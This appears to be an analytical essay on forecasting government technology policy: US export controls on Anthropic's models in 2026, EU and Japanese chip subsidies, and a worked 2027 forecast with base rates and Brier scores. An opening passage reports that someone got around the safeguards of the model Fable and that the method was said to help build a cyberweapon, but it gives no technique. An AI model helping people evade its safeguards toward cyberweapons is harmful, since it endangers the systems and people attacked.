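The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said someone had found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's reaction to the concerns.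 S&P Global reports that when Congress asked the export-control chief whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, he said the government had based it on its own evaluation of the risks.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it ended the restrictions by lifting the licence requirement for both models, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, according to DW.

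The legal basis was untested. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it restricted people from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply to a prompt as a release of its technology. A customer sued on 23 June.

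The table lists the earlier texts that a forecaster could have consulted.

| Date | Text | Pointed towards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies | Control, weakly |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule covers some models' trained parameters | Control |
| May 2025 | Officials stop enforcing it | No control |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan promotes AI exports to allies, but also security tests of the strongest models | Mostly no control |
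| January 2026 | The House of Representatives passes a bill to extend export controls to remote access | Control later, through a new law |
| 2 June 2026 | An executive order rules out licensing of AI models | No control |

The last text, an executive order, was the most misleading. Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, and then signed a weaker version, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order made cooperation with AI companies voluntary and expressly disclaimed any power to create licensing requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement under a different law. The order had also given officials 60 days to design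 a test for dangerous models, but the test was almost certainly not ready when the letter went out, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

Suppose a forecaster had asked in early June whether the government would restrict exports of an American AI model during 2026. The 2018 law had been in force for seven full years without such a restriction, so Laplace's rule gives 1 in 9, or 11%. Someone who took the executive order seriously might have cut that to 3%. The government did impose a restriction, so both forecasts were poor, and the one based on the order was worse, with a Brier score of 0.94 against 0.79 (lower is better).

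The better clues were about the company and its product. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. The Wilson Center cites people involved in the talks who say that Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March that the new system was an "unstoppable weapon". If that account is right, the strongest security language about the model came from its maker, and a forecaster who coded only official texts would have missed it.

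On the day of the partial reprieve, another AI developer said that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. No licence rule required this, so a question limited to export restrictions would also have missed it.

### The European Union

In October 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, named ten critical technology areas and asked member states to assess the risks in four of them first: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Export controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers followed in September 2025. For AI the Commission mostly offered money, including €20 billion promised in February 2025 for very large data centres. A forecaster could have used the list to guess which technologies the EU would act on, but not whether it would subsidise or restrict them.

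Europe's most consequential chip restriction, the Dutch limits on exports of chipmaking machines, came before the list. The Netherlands published them in June 2023, after months of American pressure. EU countries control much of export policy and most subsidy money, so forecasters have to read national texts as well as those from Brussels.

The split also explains much of the trouble with the European Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. The Act supports the EU's goal of making 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, said the EU was very unlikely to meet that goal. It cited the Commission's forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. At that pace Europe would reach 20% around 2065.

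Even the 11.7% forecast may be too high, because it dates from July 2024, a year before Intel cancelled the factories it had planned in Germany with about €10 billion of state aid. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the €86 billion expected under the act. The rest was supposed to come from member states and companies. Some national subsidies did arrive, such as €5 billion from Germany for a factory in Dresden led by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

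### Japan

Japan passed its Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022. That December the cabinet designated 11 kinds of "specified critical products", including chips, batteries, permanent magnets, antibiotics, fertiliser and ship parts, and it later added electronic components. All 11 original products got money from a supplementary budget of about 1.04 trillion yen, so the list had no false positives as a predictor of funding.

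Chips and batteries received about two-thirds of the total funding, and ship parts less than 1%. Parliament passed the budget about three weeks before the cabinet made the designations official. Officials had prepared the list and the funding together, so the list shows where money was going but gave little warning of it.

The largest chip subsidies went through other channels. In June 2022, six months before the designation, the government approved up to 476 billion yen for a TSMC factory in Kumamoto under a different law. By spring 2025 it had promised Rapidus, a new company trying to make the most advanced chips, about 1.7 trillion yen, which is more than the first budget for all 11 products.

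Aid did not always lead to a factory. Nissan cancelled a battery plant in May 2025, eight months after the government approved support for it.

Japan's main chip restriction, like the Dutch one, followed an American decision more closely than it followed a domestic list. In March 2023 Tokyo announced controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, which took effect that July. Both countries acted within nine months of the American controls of October 2022, after talks with Washington. When the United States wants to restrict a product that an ally makes, the American rule may be the best available document for forecasting what the ally will do.

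### Which texts predicted well

The kind of text seems to matter more than the country that issued it.

| Kind of text | Examples | What a reader could have predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Broad technology list | US since 2020, EU in 2023 | Very little |
| Money already in a budget | CHIPS Act grants, Japan's 11 products | Which industries got subsidies, but not always how |
| Tax credit promised for ten years | Inflation Reduction Act | Support for three years |
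| Production goal | EU's 20% | The direction, at best |
| Strategy | AI Action Plan | Publications and new programmes |
| Speech | Sullivan in 2022 | The reasoning behind a rule already on its way |
| Executive order | 2 June 2026 | The opposite of what happened ten days later |

Laws with funding attached predicted subsidies well in the United States and Japan, as did China's 2014 chip guideline. The main exception is the European Chips Act, which suggests that for a promise to be a good predictor, the money has to belong to the body making it and should already be in a budget. Sums that a government hopes to attract from others are closer to a goal than a commitment.

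None of these laws would have helped forecast export restrictions, because governments impose those under older laws that grant general powers. Officials decide where to use these powers years after the laws pass. The American rules are based on a 2018 act and the Japanese rules on a 1949 trade law.

### Do elections make strategies less reliable?

Some evidence suggests that US policies may not survive a change of administration. Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before Trump took office, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing it within four months. Trump also cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI, and the tax credit for electric car buyers ended seven years early.

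But other policies survived a change of president. Trump kept the basic structure of the October 2022 chip controls, which built on a law from his first term. Biden had kept Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods and raised some of them. The Geological Survey's minerals list grew under both presidents.

Several of the sharpest reversals happened without an election. The same administration blocked the H20 chip and then allowed it within three months, and it imposed licensing of AI models ten days after disclaiming it. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, found that the White House's response to security problems had departed from its own plan. China also reverses itself without elections, as it did with its zero-COVID rules and October 2025 export controls.

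Japan also fits the idea poorly. It has had three prime ministers since the 2022 law, and its chip subsidies grew under the first two. All three came from the same party, and Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, was the economic security minister when the cabinet chose the 11 products. A transfer of power to a rival party may be what matters, and elections often don't produce one.

Differences in what outsiders can see also bias the comparison. European auditors publish findings that a goal is out of reach, and American think tanks can check a plan item by item, while Chinese officials count many of their own results. Failed promises are therefore easier to find in democracies, even if they are no more common there. But democracies are not always more open. China invited comments on its draft controls on AI exports, while the US government's letter to Anthropic was private and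 took effect within hours.

The White House has changed party only once since the laws of 2022, so nobody can separate the effect of elections from the effect of Trump. For forecasts of American policy that end before the next presidential term begins in January 2029, it would be more useful to know how often an administration contradicts its own recent texts, but nobody has counted that.

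## A worked forecast for 2027

In December 2026 a forecaster can ask one question about each of the four kinds of state action and settle them all by the end of 2027. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score in a recent forecasting tournament at RAND, an American research organisation, gets a base rate from historical data and then adjusts it, according to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*. The four forecasts here do the same. The base rates come mostly from counts, but the adjustments are judgements, and another careful forecaster could choose different ones.

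| Action | Counts as yes | Does not count | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export restriction | China publishes a final technology export catalogue with at least one entry covering large AI models | A second draft; the interim registration rule | Commerce ministry notice |
| Subsidy | China's finance ministry, directly or through a fund in which it is the largest shareholder, puts together at least 50 billion yuan of new capital for a fund mainly for AI or chips | City funds; general technology funds | China's company register or a ministry statement |
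| Espionage | US prosecutors announce or unseal a charge of stealing trade secrets about AI software or AI chips, and say the defendant meant them for someone in China | Lawsuits; charges of hacking, fraud or smuggling alone | Court record or Justice Department announcement |
| Influence campaign | A national government, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok or X publishes evidence of a covert campaign mainly about another country's AI industry, and says a state or its contractor is probably behind it | Speeches without evidence; accounts described only as "Chinese" or "Russian" | The published report |

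The last three questions cover the calendar year 2027. The catalogue also counts if it appears in the rest of December 2026. The forecasts are 85% for the catalogue, 25% for the fund, 75% for the charge and 80% for the campaign.

### The export catalogue: 85%

The answer is yes only if the ministries finish the catalogue by the end of 2027 and keep large models in it. The October draft has 441 days until then, and the last two drafts became final after 356 and 194 days. Because both took less than 441 days, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance that the ministries will finish in time.

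Ministries also drop items between draft and final version. The draft of December 2022 proposed seven additions, according to KPMG (2024), and the final version left out some of them, including CRISPR gene editing. Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023) counts four additions in the final version. The main addition in the 2025 draft, battery cathode technology, survived. If the four were all among the original seven, five of eight proposed additions survived, which the same rule turns into 6/10, or 60%. The base rate is therefore:

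0.75 × 0.60 = 45%

The planning texts don't change this figure, because the 15th Five-Year Plan and the "AI Plus" opinion gave conflicting signals on openness, and the draft is far more specific than either.

Current events change the estimate a lot. The commerce ministry (商务部) requires exporters to register until the revised catalogue takes effect, so a rule already in force refers to the final version. A forecaster could reasonably raise the chance of finishing on time to 90% (judgement). Large models are also central to the draft and have two separate entries, only one of which has to survive for the forecast to hold. Xinhuanet (新华网) quotes the ministry as saying that most AI technology can still leave China freely, which answers the most likely objection. Together these points support a 95% chance of keeping at least one entry (judgement). The forecast is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 85%.

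The main risk to this forecast is a deal with Washington, since China suspended its October 2025 mineral rules within weeks of a summit. But talks alone may not stop the ministries, which published the draft while the two countries were making progress in their AI dialogue, according to PBS News.

A joint statement promising restraint on technology controls, or silence until the end of August 2027, would lower the forecast by at least ten points. A ministry announcement that the final version is coming soon would raise it by about ten.

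### A new national fund: 25%

China launched rounds of its chip fund in 2014, 2019 and 2024 and a national AI fund in January 2025, and all four would have passed the 50-billion threshold. The record starts with the 2014 round, so counting that round would inflate the rate. That leaves three launches in about 12.25 years:

1 − e^(−3/12.25) ≈ 22%

The AI fund drew on money from the third chip round. A stricter forecaster would count only two launches and start at 15%.

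Planning texts have been a good sign that a fund was coming when they called for one, as the 2014 guideline did, but not when they only named chips, as Made in China 2025 did. The 2026 texts are more like Made in China 2025. They promise "unconventional measures" for chips and give chip breakthroughs top priority, but they don't announce a new national fund. They raise the odds of one by a factor of perhaps 1.5 (judgement).

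Recent events point slightly the other way. The spacing of the chip fund's rounds points to 2029, and state insurers and cities are already setting up chip funds of their own. Multiplying the odds by 0.8 allows for this (judgement). Odds are the chance of yes divided by the chance of no, so 22% is 0.28:

0.28 × 1.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34, and 0.34 / 1.34 ≈ 25%

Raising the forecast by ten points means multiplying the odds by about 1.6. A news report that the finance ministry was asking state banks to contribute would probably justify that increase, and a State Council text calling for a new fund would justify a much larger one. If nothing happens by the end of June, the forecast should fall to 13%.

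### A charge over AI secrets: 75%

Nobody has published a full list of American charges over AI secrets, so the base rate here is a minimum. Prosecutors charged Apple engineers with stealing self-driving car secrets in 2018, 2019 and 2023, and each engineer had taken or sought a job with a Chinese-linked company. They charged Linwei Ding of Google in 2024. Prosecutors therefore brought at least one such case in four of the eight years from 2018 to 2025, or 50%.

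The planning texts add no information beyond the base rate here. China designated AI in 2017, before all four cases, so the base rate already includes any effect of the designation.

The number of cases should rise because AI secrets have become far more valuable and American agencies spent 2026 accusing Chinese companies of copying models. The median theft in Kao and Tadepalli's data became public 2.2 years after it began, so charges in 2027 would often concern thefts from 2024 and 2025, when the AI boom was well under way. Better relations between Washington and Beijing could hold prosecutors back. Doubling the rate of cases seems a fair judgement. At the old rate, the chance of a year without a case is 50%. At double the rate it is 0.5², or 25%, so the forecast is a 75% chance of at least one case in 2027.

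This question can resolve yes more easily than one about state espionage, because the secrets could be meant for a private Chinese company. A yes would therefore not by itself mean that prosecutors had alleged state spying. A stricter version would require a charge of economic espionage. Of the four cases, only Ding's included that charge. That is one year in eight, which gives 2/10 by Laplace's rule, and doubling the rate gives 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

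Three months without a case would lower the forecast to 65%. The forecast would rise by about ten points if the Justice Department revived something like its China Initiative or prosecutors began treating distillation as theft of trade secrets.

### An attributed influence campaign: 80%

OpenAI's June 2026 report would barely pass, because the company judged that one group of operators probably worked for a government contractor. X's August announcement would fail, because a "Chinese bot farm" does not have to belong to a state.

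The base rate depends heavily on where the count begins. Mandiant began tracking Dragonbridge in 2019. If 2026 is the only year since then with a qualifying report, Laplace's rule gives 2/10, or 20%. If the count starts in 2026, when data centres had become a national political argument in the United States, it gives 2/3, or 67%. The recent figure deserves more weight, perhaps three times as much (judgement):

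0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 67% ≈ 55%

China's planning texts again add nothing, because the designation of AI is much older than the campaigns.

Current events make a yes more likely. Platforms are looking for these campaigns, and American politicians want evidence of them. The question also covers accusations by any government against any state, so a Chinese ministry could resolve it as yes by publishing evidence against the United States. Multiplying the odds by three gives 79%, rounded to 80% (judgement).

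A new platform report describing an AI campaign without naming a state would raise the forecast by about ten points, because investigators often later identify who employed the operators. If OpenAI stopped publishing its threat reports, the forecast should fall by at least ten points.

### What tests such forecasts have had

The largest archive of technology-policy forecasts contains 298 scored questions and about 200,000 forecasts by 3,433 people. It comes from a programme, now closed, that began as Foretell, a CSET pilot on technology and security. Foretell became part of INFER, a programme at the University of Maryland, in January 2022, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative later succeeded INFER.

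The archive ranks forecasters by relative Brier score, which compares them with one another, not with a base rate. Researchers could check whether the crowd beat a base rate, because the archive also keeps the crowd's forecasts over the life of each question. But nobody seems to have published that comparison for US–China technology questions, from this archive or from Metaculus.

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, explain that Foretell linked near-term trends to larger scenarios that interest policymakers. One question was about American chip exports to China and was resolved with United Nations trade data. Such questions have clear answers, but they measure trade, which can change without any government action.

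RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China* (2020), a question about new export controls in 2021, was closer to state action. It drew 119 forecasts from 88 people, so at most 31 were revisions. It stopped taking forecasts on 1 April, with nine months of the year left.

A carefully worded forecasting question can still produce a misleading answer. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered controls on frontier AI between November 2025 and July 2026, but its rules excluded any control limited to one company. In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models through a letter to Anthropic alone. The letter would probably not have counted, so a forecaster who correctly expected the government to act could have lost points.

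The one comparison of experts with crowds is about whether China could make advanced chipmaking machines by 2026 and 2030. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to forecast China's lithography leap* (2026), a summary of a RAND report, says that a panel of experts was slightly more accurate than the crowd, partly because the experts stressed how little time China had. Nobody can score the 2030 forecasts yet, so this is thin evidence.

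AI forecasters have a longer record, but mostly on general questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did about as well as superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) on ForecastBench, a benchmark the paper calls relatively easy. The superforecasters scored 0.111 and 0.115 on two sets of its questions.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models news articles improved their forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others. The models sometimes put too much weight on rumours or recent events, or strayed from the question's definitions. A rumour about a chip fund or a loose definition of "state-linked" could cause the same errors in 2027, although stronger models have appeared since then.

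Nobody seems to have published a probability for the October 2026 draft. Webster (2026) came closest that August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* He argued that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control, and that people who quoted Xi Jinping's July call for open source had overlooked his next point, about keeping AI secure and controllable. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) still called the draft "a surprise proposal", three months after reports that officials were consulting AI companies. Webster's reading has held up well, but it can't be scored because he gave no probability.

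### Revising the forecasts

A forecast for a whole year should fall as the year passes without the event. If a fund, charge or report is equally likely to appear in any month, the remaining chance is 1 − (1 − p)^t, where p is the December forecast and t is the share of the year left.

The catalogue needs a different schedule because the earlier lags point to mid-2027. Its 90% chance of being finished on time can be divided into 5 points before April, 25 in the second quarter, 35 in the third and 25 in the fourth (judgement). The table shows where each forecast should stand if there is no news.

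| Question | Base rate | December 2026 | End of March | End of June | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export catalogue | 45% | 85% | 85% | 81% | 68% |
| National fund | 22% | 25% | 19% | 13% | 7% |
| AI secrets charge | 50% | 75% | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Influence campaign | 55% | 80% | 70% | 55% | 33% |

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research in which language models usually changed their forecasts too little when given new evidence. Writing down this schedule in advance makes the same error easier to spot in people. Forecasters should log each revision with its date and the event that caused it, and leave the December figures unchanged.

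### Scoring the set

At the start of 2028 the forecaster should compare the Brier scores of the December forecasts and the base rates. The most likely result is that everything except the fund happens. The December forecasts would then have an average score of 0.047 and the base rates 0.201.

That would look impressive, but luck could easily produce it. With these numbers, the December forecasts beat the base rates whenever the catalogue appears and at least one of the charge and the campaign also happens. Suppose the base rates were right all along and the adjustments were worthless. The adjusted forecasts would still win with this probability:

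0.45 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.45) ≈ 35%

If the adjusted forecasts were right, they would win 0.85 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.20), or about 81% of the time. So a win is only 2.3 times as likely if the adjustments are good as if they are worthless. After a win, a forecaster who was initially undecided should be about 70% confident in the adjustments. A loss wouldn't be conclusive either, since good adjustments would lose about 19% of the time.

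These figures treat the four questions as independent, but the questions are related. A warmer relationship between Washington and Beijing could delay the catalogue, discourage prosecutors and make officials less eager to publish accusations, so the four questions amount to fewer than four separate tests. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) calls an earlier study with 10 questions relatively small and compares it with a tournament that used 600.

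The set is an even weaker test of planning documents, because the documents changed only the forecast for the fund, which would have been 18% without them. A forecaster could test the plans by pairing questions, for example whether a national fund will buy shares in a maker of humanoid robots, which the 15th plan favours, and whether it will buy shares in an equally fast-growing company in an industry the plan doesn't mention.
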